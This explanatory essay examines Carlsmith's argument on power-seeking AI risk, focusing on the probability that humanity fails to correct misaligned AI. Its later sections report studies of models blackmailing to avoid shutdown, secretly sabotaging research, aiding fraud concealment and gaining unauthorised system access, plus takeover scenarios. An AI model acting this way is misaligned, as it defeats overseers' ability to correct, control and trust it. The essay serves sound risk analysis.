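# How far failure to correct misaligned AI depends on alignment difficulty and AI capability

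## The six-step argument and its correction step

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. Extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent loss of control over that future may be another. Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause one. In their scenario, people build AI systems that plan and act in the world more capably than humans do, but the systems turn out to pursue objectives their designers didn't intend. Because power helps with almost any objective, the systems gather it, and humans cannot take it back.

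In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, turned this fear into an argument with six premises. He gave each a probability and multiplied them to estimate a roughly 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. His fifth premise, the correction step, is that humanity fails to stop misaligned AI after it has done enormous damage. Assuming that damage has occurred, he put the probability of failure at 40%. How far that number should depend on the facts behind the first four premises is disputed, and the answer considerably affects the final estimate.

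### The six premises

All six claims concern the period up to 2070. The table lists them in plain words, with Carlsmith's 2021 probability for each. Each probability is conditional on the claims above it being true, so the probabilities can be multiplied, and the last column shows the running product.

| Premise | Claim | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (a kind of advanced AI agent, defined below) | 65% | 65% |
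| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
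| 6 | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Under these numbers, the world has about a 13.5% chance of reaching the situation described in premise 4. This consists of a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses control and an 8.1% chance that it suffers trillion-dollar damage but avoids permanent disempowerment. The final estimate is proportional to the fifth number, so raising that number from 40% to 80% would raise the estimate to about 10%.

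Carlsmith asked readers to treat these estimates as tentative. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### What the terms cover

An APS system has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or political strategy, and persuasion. Agentic planning means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world. AlphaGo, the program that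 beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

Carlsmith deliberately set this threshold low. He wanted a condition that any dangerous system would have to meet, and accepted that some systems meeting it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. Premise 1 can therefore come true with systems that are somewhat better than the best humans at a few important tasks, or with systems far beyond humans at nearly everything, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who later has to stop them.

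Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour *misaligned* when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has made a mistake, but it was still trying to do what its designers wanted. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between an employee who gives a poor presentation and one who steals from the company. Misaligned behaviour need not involve *power-seeking*. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the system is not trying to extend or keep its control. It would be misaligned power-seeking if the flaw instead led the system to hack into extra computers, make backup copies of itself or resist the engineers who came to switch it off.

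Premise 3 is that it is much harder to build a system that avoids this kind of behaviour than one that shows it but that somebody would still want to use. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power on any input. He was much less sure that it would be difficult to build one that behaves well on the inputs it will actually receive, which is largely why he gave the premise a probability of 40%. "Much harder" covers anything from a problem that a careful, well-funded laboratory could solve to one that nobody can.

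Premise 4 is about high-impact failures, in which misaligned power-seeking by deployed systems causes more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. That total may come from many systems and incidents. For comparison, Carlsmith cites about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and an estimated $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

Correction means that people notice misaligned power-seeking and prevent the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. It can be easy, as in Carlsmith's example of a laboratory that notices an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It can also be very hard. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers around the world might be difficult to eradicate even if everyone agreed that it should be eradicated.

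Correction fails, in the sense of premise 5, only if the power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone. This could happen without any single system taking over the world, because many misaligned systems could compete with one another, as human institutions do, and leave humans in roughly the position chimpanzees are in now.

### The bar after premise 5

The fifth premise in Carlsmith's report ends with "| (1)–(4)". The vertical bar is standard probability notation for "given that", so the premise's probability is conditional on the first four premises being true.

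Take a school bus that runs late on 20 of the 200 school days in a year. On a day picked at random, its chance of being late is 10%. Now suppose that snow fell on 20 of those 200 days and that the bus was late on 12 of the 20. The chance that the bus is late, on the supposition of snow, is 12 in 20:

P(late) = 10%, but P(late | snow) = 60%.

A parent who looks out at a white street and still says 10% has answered the wrong question.

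Carlsmith's 40% is the probability that humanity loses control altogether, given that APS systems exist, the incentives to use them are strong, safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and the damage has already passed a trillion dollars. The overall probability that AI disempowers humanity by 2070 is 5.4% on his figures.

This is hard to do well, and Carlsmith said so. Among the possible biases of his method he listed the difficulty of imagining what one would believe if the earlier premises really had come true, with the result that a forecaster may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. (He also worried that the sheer number of premises might drag the product down.)

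### Why 40%

Carlsmith's brief explanation of the number gives reasons for both hope and concern. A trillion dollars of damage is very far from the disempowerment of humanity, and he did not think it inevitable that the first would grow into the second, especially if AI capabilities rise slowly. But a world that has suffered this much damage from misaligned AI, with the earlier premises also true, looked "dire" to him. It might begin to respond effectively at that point, but he thought this far from certain.

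In his chapter on correction, Carlsmith wrote that a frightening incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans, including measures that would have seemed out of the question beforehand. He pointed to nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after well-known accidents. But he thought an adequate response would probably have to address at least one of the factors that produced the problem: the difficulty of making APS systems safe, the strong incentives to deploy them anyway, and the number of actors able to take the risk.

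Those factors appear in the table. Premise 3 covers the difficulty, premise 2 covers the incentives, and the number of actors is one of his main reasons for thinking premise 4 likely. Under premise 4, he also expected a good number of warning shots, meaning smaller misaligned acts that people catch and contain, before any trillion-dollar failure. If such a failure still happens, people will have had warnings and not responded well enough.

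So Carlsmith plainly saw a connection between the fifth premise and the earlier ones, and the 40% presumably includes some allowance for it. But he does not say how large that allowance is, what the figure would be if alignment were only moderately hard or nearly impossible, or how much it would change with the systems' capability.

### His later estimates

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his overall estimated probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 to above 10%, about twice the original figure.

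Updated estimates for the separate premises are harder to find. In *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, a lecture from March 2022, Carlsmith said that he had become more worried, "especially for premises two through five", but had not really pinned down his current estimates. If premises 2 to 5 all rose in the same proportion, just enough to bring the total to 10%, the fifth premise, which concerns correction, would go from 40% to about 47%. If only the fifth rose, it would have to reach about 78%. Neither figure is Carlsmith's, and the gap between them shows that the new total is a weak guide to the fifth premise.

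A shorter version of the report, written for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), appeared in March 2023. In its conclusion, quoted in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), Carlsmith repeats the overall figure of more than 10% and describes the steps in words. He calls powerful AI agents within his lifetime "more likely than not" and the failure of efforts to contain and correct the problem "plausible". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys the entire future of the human species. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and does not separate the six premises, so it cannot be used to update the 40% either.

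*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, October 2023) compares Carlsmith's 2021 numbers with those of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The forecasting company Good Judgment had asked them to review his report. They thought hard alignment more likely than he did (58% against 40%) and high-impact failure less likely (25% against 65%). Their first four numbers multiply to about a 10% chance of reaching a trillion dollars of damage, not far from Carlsmith's 13.5%. At the fifth premise, the correction step, they said 5% and he said 40%, which accounts for most of the gap between their estimates of the chance of disempowerment.

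Carlsmith was not much persuaded by the superforecasters' written arguments, though he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view. Other readers have argued that his probability for the fifth step should be higher, for a reason close to one in his own account. Riley Harris (2023), in a *Summary* of the shorter version, says in passing that everything that leads people to deploy misaligned systems would also make the failures harder to correct.

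One objection to the 40% is that the probability of the fifth step depends on how the world came to be in such trouble. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment is probably very hard, the systems are probably very capable, and the people in charge have probably handled both badly. Those conditions also make correction likely to fail, so a forecaster who takes the first four premises seriously should put the fifth well above 40%.

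## What a conditional probability must take into account

A probability conditional on the first four premises should already account for whatever we would learn about the world from the damage. The critics' objection therefore succeeds only if Carlsmith left out some of that evidence when he chose his 40%.

### Why correlation does not spoil the multiplication

The probability of B given A is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability that A is true. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, treat this ratio as the standard definition. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the chain rule:

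P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The chain rule works even when A and B are not independent. In the school bus example, snow fell on 10% of days, and the bus was late on 60% of those. Snow and lateness are strongly correlated, but the chain rule still gives the correct result of 10% × 60% = 6%, or 12 days out of 200 with both snow and a late bus. A parent who multiplied 10% by the bus's overall lateness rate, also 10%, would expect only two such days, because the second number should be the lateness rate on snowy days.

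The rule extends to any number of premises, as long as each probability is conditional on all the premises before it. So correlation between the premises, however strong, could mean that some of Carlsmith's probabilities are wrong, but not that he was wrong to multiply them.

### An example with three kinds of world

An example with invented figures shows how wrong such a number can be. Suppose that premises 1 and 2 are true, so APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to use them. Alignment may be easy, moderate or hard, with a probability of one third each. Premises 3 and 4 both come true in 5% of the easy worlds, 30% of the moderate ones and 80% of the hard ones. (Premise 3 can occasionally hold even where alignment is easy, because it compares the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building unsafe ones, which can be easier still.) Among the worlds where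 the trillion-dollar failure happens, correction fails in 5% of the easy ones, 30% of the moderate ones and 90% of the hard ones.

The table applies these percentages to 1,200 imagined worlds.

| | Easy | Middling | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds at the start | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Worlds where premises 3 and 4 hold | 20 | 120 | 320 | 460 |
| Share of those 460 worlds | 4% | 26% | 70% | 100% |
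| Worlds where correction then fails | 1 | 36 | 288 | 325 |

A forecaster who gives the three kinds of world equal weight will average the three failure rates: (5% + 30% + 90%) / 3 = 42%. But the 460 worlds that reach the damage are not an equal mixture. Most of the easy worlds have dropped out, and most of the hard ones remain. Each failure rate should count in proportion to its kind's share of the 460:

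(4.3% × 5%) + (26.1% × 30%) + (69.6% × 90%) ≈ 71%

The last row of the table gives the same answer, since 325 is 71% of 460.

The chance that premises 3 and 4 hold is 460 in 1,200, or 38%. Multiplying this by 71% gives a 27% chance that the damage happens and correction then fails, which matches the 325 worlds out of 1,200. Multiplying by 42% instead would give 16%, or about 192 worlds, so the forecaster would miss about 133 worlds in which humanity loses control.

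This matters only if the three kinds of world differ both in how often premises 3 and 4 come true and in how often correction fails. If premises 3 and 4 came true equally often in all three, the shares would stay at one third each and 42% would be correct. It would also be correct if correction failed equally often in all three, because changing the shares would then make no difference. The size of the effect depends on the covariance, which measures how much the two rates vary together. Here it is the 27.1% joint probability minus the 16.0% from the mistaken product, or 11.1 percentage points. Dividing that by the 38.3% chance of reaching the damage gives 29 percentage points, the difference between 42% and 71%.

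Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, describes the same mechanism in words in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He argues that a world that has already passed several unlikely stages probably contains "some underlying force" that connects them all, which makes the later stages much more likely than they looked at the outset. In the example, that force is the difficulty of alignment.

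### What the 42% stands for

Comparing the 71% with the plain probability of premise 5, without supposing any damage, would be misleading. Premise 5 is that some of "this" power-seeking, meaning the kind that did the damage in premise 4, goes on to disempower nearly everyone, so it can be true only if premise 4 is true. Its plain probability, 27% in the example, is therefore lowered by the possibility that the damage never happens.

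A football team's chance of losing a cup final works the same way. It rises as soon as the team reaches the final, because only finalists can lose one, so the rise doesn't measure how well the team plays.

On Carlsmith's figures, the unconditional probability of premise 5 is about 5.4%, and it rises to 40% given the first four premises. This increase doesn't show that he allowed for correlation, because the numbers would be the same if he thought correction equally likely to fail in every kind of world.

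The 42% in the example is a better point of comparison because it is already conditional on the damage. It is the chance that correction would fail if a trillion-dollar disaster struck, estimated without updating beliefs about how hard alignment is. The 29-point difference between 42% and 71% is therefore entirely due to what the disaster reveals about the difficulty of alignment.

### How far the reweighting can go

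The 71% is a weighted average of 5%, 30% and 90%. Conditioning on the damage changes the weights, but the average can't exceed 90%, which it would reach only if every easy and middling world were ruled out. Someone who thinks correction is 95% likely to fail must therefore believe that failure is at least 95% likely in at least one kind of world, and the correlation is not a reason to believe that.

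Even if correction always failed in the hard worlds, the average probability of failure would rise only from 71% to 78%, because middling worlds still make up about a quarter of those that reach the damage. To be nearly certain of failure, the forecaster would also have to think that middling worlds hardly ever reach the damage, or that correction usually fails in them too.

There is also a limit on how much any weight can grow. Conditioning multiplies the weight of each kind of world by the chance that such a world reaches the damage, divided by the average chance. Since no chance exceeds 100%, no weight can grow by a factor of more than one divided by the average. Carlsmith gives premises 3 and 4 a joint probability of 40% × 65% = 26%, given the first two, so the factor is at most 3.8. If he had initially given a 10% probability to worlds where correction is almost hopeless, they could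 make up at most 38% of the worlds that reach the damage.

Alignment difficulty may not be the only shared cause. A forecaster can divide the possible worlds further, such as by how capable the systems are, but the conditional probability will still be a weighted average.

### Three separate claims

Disputes about the fifth premise often mix up three claims that need quite different support.

The chain rule lets us multiply the probabilities of correlated premises, provided that each probability really is conditional on the earlier premises.

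Another claim is that Carlsmith did not condition enough when he arrived at 40%, which could easily be true. Soares makes a complaint of this kind when he calls the steps "(allegedly conditional)" and says that multiplying their probabilities tends to give answers that are much too low, a tendency known as the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepts that a product of properly conditional probabilities would be correct, but he doubts that people make their later probabilities extreme enough.

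Showing that 40% is too low does not establish that the true figure is near 100%. Properly accounting for correlation might raise the estimate from 40% to 50% or 70%, which would leave humanity with a real chance of recovery. Soares's figure of 95% for premise 5 requires both a link between the premises and a very bleak view of nearly all the worlds in which the damage happens.

### Did Carlsmith condition enough?

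Asking a forecaster again with an extra fact can show whether they have conditioned on enough. If they say 40% given the first four premises, and still say 40% whether told that alignment is easy or nearly impossible, then either they think alignment difficulty doesn't affect correction or they haven't taken it into account. A fuller test would collect the probability that correction fails in each kind of world, along with the chance that each kind reaches the damage, and compare the weighted average with the forecaster's single number.

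The 40% alone doesn't show whether Carlsmith conditioned correctly. It is close to the 42% in the three-world example only because of the figures invented for that example. If the failure rates were 5%, 20% and 50%, with everything else unchanged, the simple average would be 25% and the properly weighted average 40%, so a forecaster who held those views and conditioned correctly would report the same number as Carlsmith.

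Carlsmith gives no such breakdown, so the evidence has to come from his wording and from other numbers in his report. Some of it shows real conditioning. He says that the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once premises 2 and 3 are true. And in an appendix, where he restates the argument without the premise about incentives, he lowers the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 35%. His reason is that unsafe systems are less likely to look attractive to deploy if nobody has a strong incentive to build them. The two figures fit together if premise 3 would have a probability of 15% in worlds without strong incentives:

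(80% × 40%) + (20% × 15%) = 35%

Whether or not he did this sum, he changed a number because one of its conditions had changed.

The evidence is thinner for premise 5. Carlsmith says he is supposing the damage "as well as the other previous premises". But his main reason for hope is that such damage is still far from disempowerment, and that reason applies whether alignment is easy or hard.

He had warned against treating premises "as less correlated than they are", but his precautions did little to prevent it. He added the shorter versions of the argument mainly to offset the effect of many premises, and said only that they might "possibly" help with correlation too. He also tried a rough simulation that drew the premises' probabilities from ranges, and noted that it missed certain correlations. If a simulation draws each probability independently, a draw with a high probability of hard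 alignment is no more likely than any other to have a high probability of failed correction. The forecaster who arrived at 16% in the three-world example made the same mistake.

Carlsmith came closest to conceding the point in his replies to Soares, where he wrote that he had been thinking about changing his probability for premise 5 "to reflect greater correlation" between a trillion dollars of damage and humanity losing control. But the ease of alignment in itself seemed to him "pretty uncorrelated" with how well civilisation responds to the problem. The three-world example is compatible with this, because an equally good response could solve an easy problem and fail against a hard one. If he is right, though, hard alignment is not also a sign that civilisation will respond badly, so a forecaster who has already raised the failure rate because the problem is harder should not raise it again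 for a worse response.

### How far people revise when they suppose something

The difficulty that Carlsmith warned about has appeared in experiments. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked 60 Princeton undergraduates about the 1992 US presidential election, which Bill Clinton won. Each student estimated the chance that Clinton had won, or lost, each of five states where the result was hard to guess. Twenty students only gave their estimates. Another twenty first supposed that he had got the same result in another state. The remaining twenty learned that he had, by watching the experimenter look up that result on a website.

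The average estimate was 51% with no condition, 53% among students who supposed the other result and 64% among those who learned it. Supposing the result thus made almost no difference, although logically it should have the same effect as learning it. The students who learned the result were also more accurate. Their average squared error was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for those who supposed it, and a person who answers 50% every time would also get 0.25. The researchers suggest that a "deficit of imagination" may leave people unable to simulate what they would think if they really believed the condition. As an example, they ask whether anyone could say in advance how discovering lions roaming their neighbourhood would change their other beliefs.

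A forecaster who supposed premises 3 and 4 as weakly as these students did would hardly change the weights on the three kinds of world, and would end up near 42% instead of 71%. But the students made quick guesses about pairs of states, while Carlsmith had written chapters on alignment and deployment before he chose his numbers. The same researchers also ran two experiments with decks of cards, where people who supposed a condition and people who learned it gave almost the same estimates on average. The supposers were still less accurate. Their average error was 16 percentage points in one experiment and 21 in the other, compared with 9 and 13 for the learners. Supposing a condition seems to make estimates less accurate fairly reliably, but it doesn't always push them in the same direction.

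Some conditional estimates are quite accurate. In the 2009 study by Zhao and colleagues, 45 students glimpsed sets of coloured shapes and then judged, for example, how likely a shape was to be square if it was red. Their estimates were off by about 10 points on average. But the students had just seen the red shapes, and nobody has seen a world in which misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage.

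In the same study, 557 people answered questions online about future events. One pair of events was NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. Across twelve such pairs, people gave the first event an average probability of 46%, and the second 45% assuming the first happened. By the chain rule, the chance of both should be about 21%, but people who judged it directly said 43%.

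At least part of the gap between the direct estimate and the product came from inflated estimates of the combinations. Participants also gave an average of 42% to the chance that the first event happens and the second does not. The first event can only happen with the second or without it, so those two probabilities should add up to the 46% that people gave for the first event, but they add up to 85%. A direct estimate that exceeds the product therefore does not by itself show that the conditional probability, or the answer from working step by step, was too low.

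Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, found a similar gap when they asked students in Dublin about Irish weather. The 60 students in the analysis put the chance of two kinds of weather on the same day 10 to 14 points above the product of their own separate estimates. Costello and Watts explain this with random errors of memory. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting, but they misread each case with some probability d. The average estimate of a plain probability P is then

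(1 − 2d) × P + d

which is closer to 50% than the true value is. The students' answers implied that d was about 0.235, so a combination with a true probability of 5% would get an average estimate of about 26%.

The model also implies a form of under-conditioning, in which someone who tries to recall only the days that meet a condition also recalls some that do not. The rarer the condition, the larger the share of wrong days. With the same d and a condition that holds on 10% of days, nearly three quarters of the recalled days would not meet the condition, so the estimate would mostly describe ordinary days. The model does not apply directly to premise 5, because nobody can recall past AI disasters on this scale. But a forecaster who supposes an unlikely catastrophe may make a similar mistake by still picturing a world much like the one they expect.

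In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight forecasters with excellent records how their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 would change if various events did or did not happen. The researchers scored each event by how much the forecasters expected to learn from it, counting both the size of the change and the likelihood of the event. In the main comparison, the highest-scoring event was AI causing deaths on a large scale and meeting an ineffectual response, at 6.3% of the possible maximum. A warning shot in which developers have to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of more than $5 million scored 1.6%.

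These forecasters evidently expect a badly handled disaster to change their minds. It is unknown whether their views would change as much as they predict, and the researchers list conditional forecasts among the reasons the task was unusually difficult. The researchers propose to check this once the earliest questions resolve in 2030.

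## How hard alignment makes correction more likely to fail

The three-world example assumed that correction fails in 5% of the easy worlds and 90% of the hard ones. There are four reasons to expect a large difference in reality too. When alignment is hard, people struggle to repair a misaligned system, failures return after each fix, safe systems are at a competitive disadvantage, and the systems meant for defence are probably also misaligned.

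### Repairing the system

Engineers can deal with a misaligned system by finding and switching off every copy. But under premise 2 people have strong incentives to use such systems, so a replacement will soon appear unless governments can stop everyone from running them. Under premise 3, a replacement that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than one that does. If alignment is only moderately hard, the engineers may find the flaw and train a better version. If it is nearly impossible, they can only keep such systems switched off everywhere for as long as the research takes.

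A failed repair may also look like a success. Carlsmith warns of "band-aids" that correct a system's behaviour but not its objectives. For example, developers might penalise a system whenever they catch it lying. They want it to learn not to lie, but it could also avoid the penalties by telling only lies they can't detect. The training may even help it learn which lies people can detect.

Experiments on current models show how correction can fail. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and that existing safety training did not reliably prevent such behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes an attempt to remove it. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a temptation very similar to the one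 in the test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on broader measures, and the researchers considered it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

A less direct and less obvious approach repaired the model more deeply. The researchers trained it on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This matched the direct approach's best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also behaved better on a broader assessment.

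Other repairs leave the flaw in place but make it harder to trigger. Models trained on insecure code may start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on up to 10,000 further examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then behaved well on standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data, for instance by asking for the answer as Python code.

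The researchers also tried mixing good and bad data from the start. One model, trained on a mix that was 90% insecure code, gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% of the same questions in the coding format. The good data often reduced misbehaviour in that format too. But these researchers had planted the flaw themselves and knew which prompts to try, while people responding to a real disaster might not know.

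### Failures that return

For Carlsmith, avoiding catastrophe means correcting the problem and also preventing it "from re-arising". If the cause remains, every new failure is another chance to lose control. Suppose people have a 95% chance of containing any given failure, independently of the others. If they find a lasting repair after two failures, the chance that at least one escapes containment is

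1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%.

If they never find one and suffer twenty failures, it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

People handle each incident equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether they find a lasting repair.

In current models, later training can partly undo a repair. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to misbehave, then used an ordinary method to suppress the behaviour, which reduced the share of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%. Training the model on 18,000 more examples of the original bad data raised the share to 14.8%.

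Training on unrelated reasoning problems hardly affected that model, but it weakened the repair of another, which had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints. After the ordinary repair, the hints still misled this second model on 5.9% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Training on the reasoning problems raised this to 11.1%.

The researchers also developed a more durable method, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. With this method, misaligned answers stayed below 2% in the first experiment, and cheating in the second rose only from 2.0% to 4.1%.

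Apparent recoveries can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples appeared to correct emergent misalignment almost at once, largely because the responses in the training data differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The misalignment also depended on minor features of the data, so the cycles are weak evidence about more deeply rooted flaws.

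Developers may also fix one kind of failure and then find another. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on blackmail, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested models from six developers and found new problems, including secret sabotage of a research project and help with concealing fraud (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). The tests were simulations designed to find failures, so they don't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use.

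Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to computer systems during evaluations. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour, and expected some of this work to get harder as models advance.

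In August 2026, Anthropic reported early positive results from AI agents that worked on fixing ten alignment failures. But it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, which weakened the ordinary repairs that He and colleagues studied.

### Safe systems that cost more

Even when researchers know how to build a safe AI system, it may cost more or do less than an unsafe one. This penalty is called the alignment tax. Carlsmith points out that, without strong coordination, the tax puts cautious actors at a disadvantage, including people who use safe AI systems to defend against misaligned ones. If a safe system needs twice as much computing power for the same work, a defender can get only half as much work done on the same budget. People could then have a working fix for misalignment and still lose, or abandon the fix to keep up.

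It is uncertain how large the tax would be. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation and safety, concludes that existing studies measure different parts of the trade-off and that researchers should not assume a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

In experiments by He and colleagues, the tax depended heavily on the method. Before the researchers taught it to cheat, a small model answered 53.8% of ordinary questions correctly. One method nearly eliminated the cheating but left accuracy at 40.8%. A more durable method suppressed cheating about as well and left accuracy at 49.7%. In a larger model, the more durable method did not reduce accuracy. Research can evidently shrink the tax for simple faults in current models. But the tax is more likely to still be high in a world where misaligned AI has just caused a trillion dollars of damage.

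### Would other AI systems keep a rogue one in check?

Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy in 2021. He accepted Carlsmith's probabilities for premises 3 and 4 but put the probability that correction fails at 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he notes that the world already contains powerful agents with bad or indifferent aims, such as China and Amazon, and argues that competition and social institutions generally keep such agents under control.

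He expects the same to happen with AI. A rogue system would appear in a world full of other advanced AIs. Specialised cyber-defence systems would block its hacking, and people could tell rival systems to fight it. Because AI depends on computing power, governments could also intercept shipments of chips or bomb data centres. Humanity would lose control only if many different systems failed in a very correlated way, which he finds implausible. He thinks it especially unlikely that American and Chinese military AIs, built to fight each other, would collaborate.

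Carlsmith replies in the same document that the world's progress on alignment is an obvious source of correlation. If nobody has worked out how to build aligned APS systems, then everyone who builds APS systems is building misaligned ones, even if their designs and mistakes differ. A partial solution might not help much if it worked only on weaker systems or carried too high an alignment tax.

This weakens some of Aschenbrenner's defences more than others. To use one misaligned APS system against another, people would have to control its opportunities and incentives well enough that it fought the other system without doing other harm. Carlsmith regards that as closely related to the alignment problem. People would also be tempted to give the system more resources and autonomy so that it could win.

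This objection doesn't apply to cyber-defence systems that are not APS systems, and Carlsmith agrees that they would be a great help if they worked. But he cautions that attackers may have the advantage and that an AI system can also gain power by persuading, deceiving or trading with people. The objection applies only partly to control of computing power. Defenders can bomb a data centre without an aligned AI, but a trained system may need far less computing power than its training did. Defenders who can't build competitive aligned systems will also get less use out of the computers they hold.

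Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for humans to remain competitive. They might build aligned APS systems that can match the misaligned ones, or they might fail to do so but have enough other advantages, such as specialised AI tools, better cybersecurity, control of computing power and existing military strength. He thinks he and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how much these other advantages are worth. To him they look mostly like "a temporary fix", assuming AI capability keeps rising.

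The shorter humanity's other advantages last, the more correction depends on alignment, because humanity must eventually either have aligned systems that can compete or coordinate to do without them. If those advantages could last indefinitely, as Aschenbrenner's argument suggests, hard alignment would matter much less.

### Misalignment, deception and collaboration

Aschenbrenner considers it fairly central whether all the AIs will "be misaligned in a very correlated way and deceive us collaboratively". Carlsmith divides this into correlated misalignment, correlated deception and active collaboration. He finds widespread misalignment very plausible and would then expect a lot of deception, because almost any power-seeking system can benefit from hiding its intentions. But each system could deceive people for its own reasons, and he does not assume that the systems collaborate.

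Carlsmith's argument that hard alignment makes correction more likely to fail requires only that misalignment is correlated across AI systems and that humans can't keep up with the misaligned ones. In one of his examples, powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website hold one another in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. Aschenbrenner's military example addresses a stronger claim than Carlsmith makes, because two armies of AI systems can remain enemies while neither is under human control.

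Deception would make correction harder, since people must notice misaligned power-seeking before they can stop it. But correction might also fail without deception. Carlsmith compares APS systems to superintelligent chimpanzees that work well for the right rewards but want food and entertainment for themselves. Some people might find them so profitable that they knowingly accept the risk, and the chimpanzees could then gain a lot of power without deceiving anyone.

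Correction would be even more likely to fail if misaligned AIs collaborated with each other. When they don't, humans have some room to bargain or to reward one system for exposing another. Carlsmith welcomes this, but he considers such exposure another temporary fix.

### How alike current systems' failures are

Different AI models do tend to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy would predict:

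similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version of this measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' own version also takes account of which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

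*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for accurate models, and finds that models from the same developer agree more on their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Research cited in *Three Ceilings* (2026) attributes such similarities to shared training data, training models on one another's outputs and similar alignment methods.

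These mistakes concern facts and predictions, so they don't show that the models share unintended objectives. They matter for correction because people may use one AI system to check another, and a checker with the same blind spots will miss the same problems. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge marked as correct 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from a model in another family. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the model from the judge's family scored 41% and the other scored 51%.

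Misbehaviour itself seems to vary more between models. Lynch and colleagues placed twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an ethically contentious experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly in a single run, and the remaining ten never did in a combined 200 runs. But every model sometimes interfered without permission and told the team, and one did so in 13 of 20 runs.

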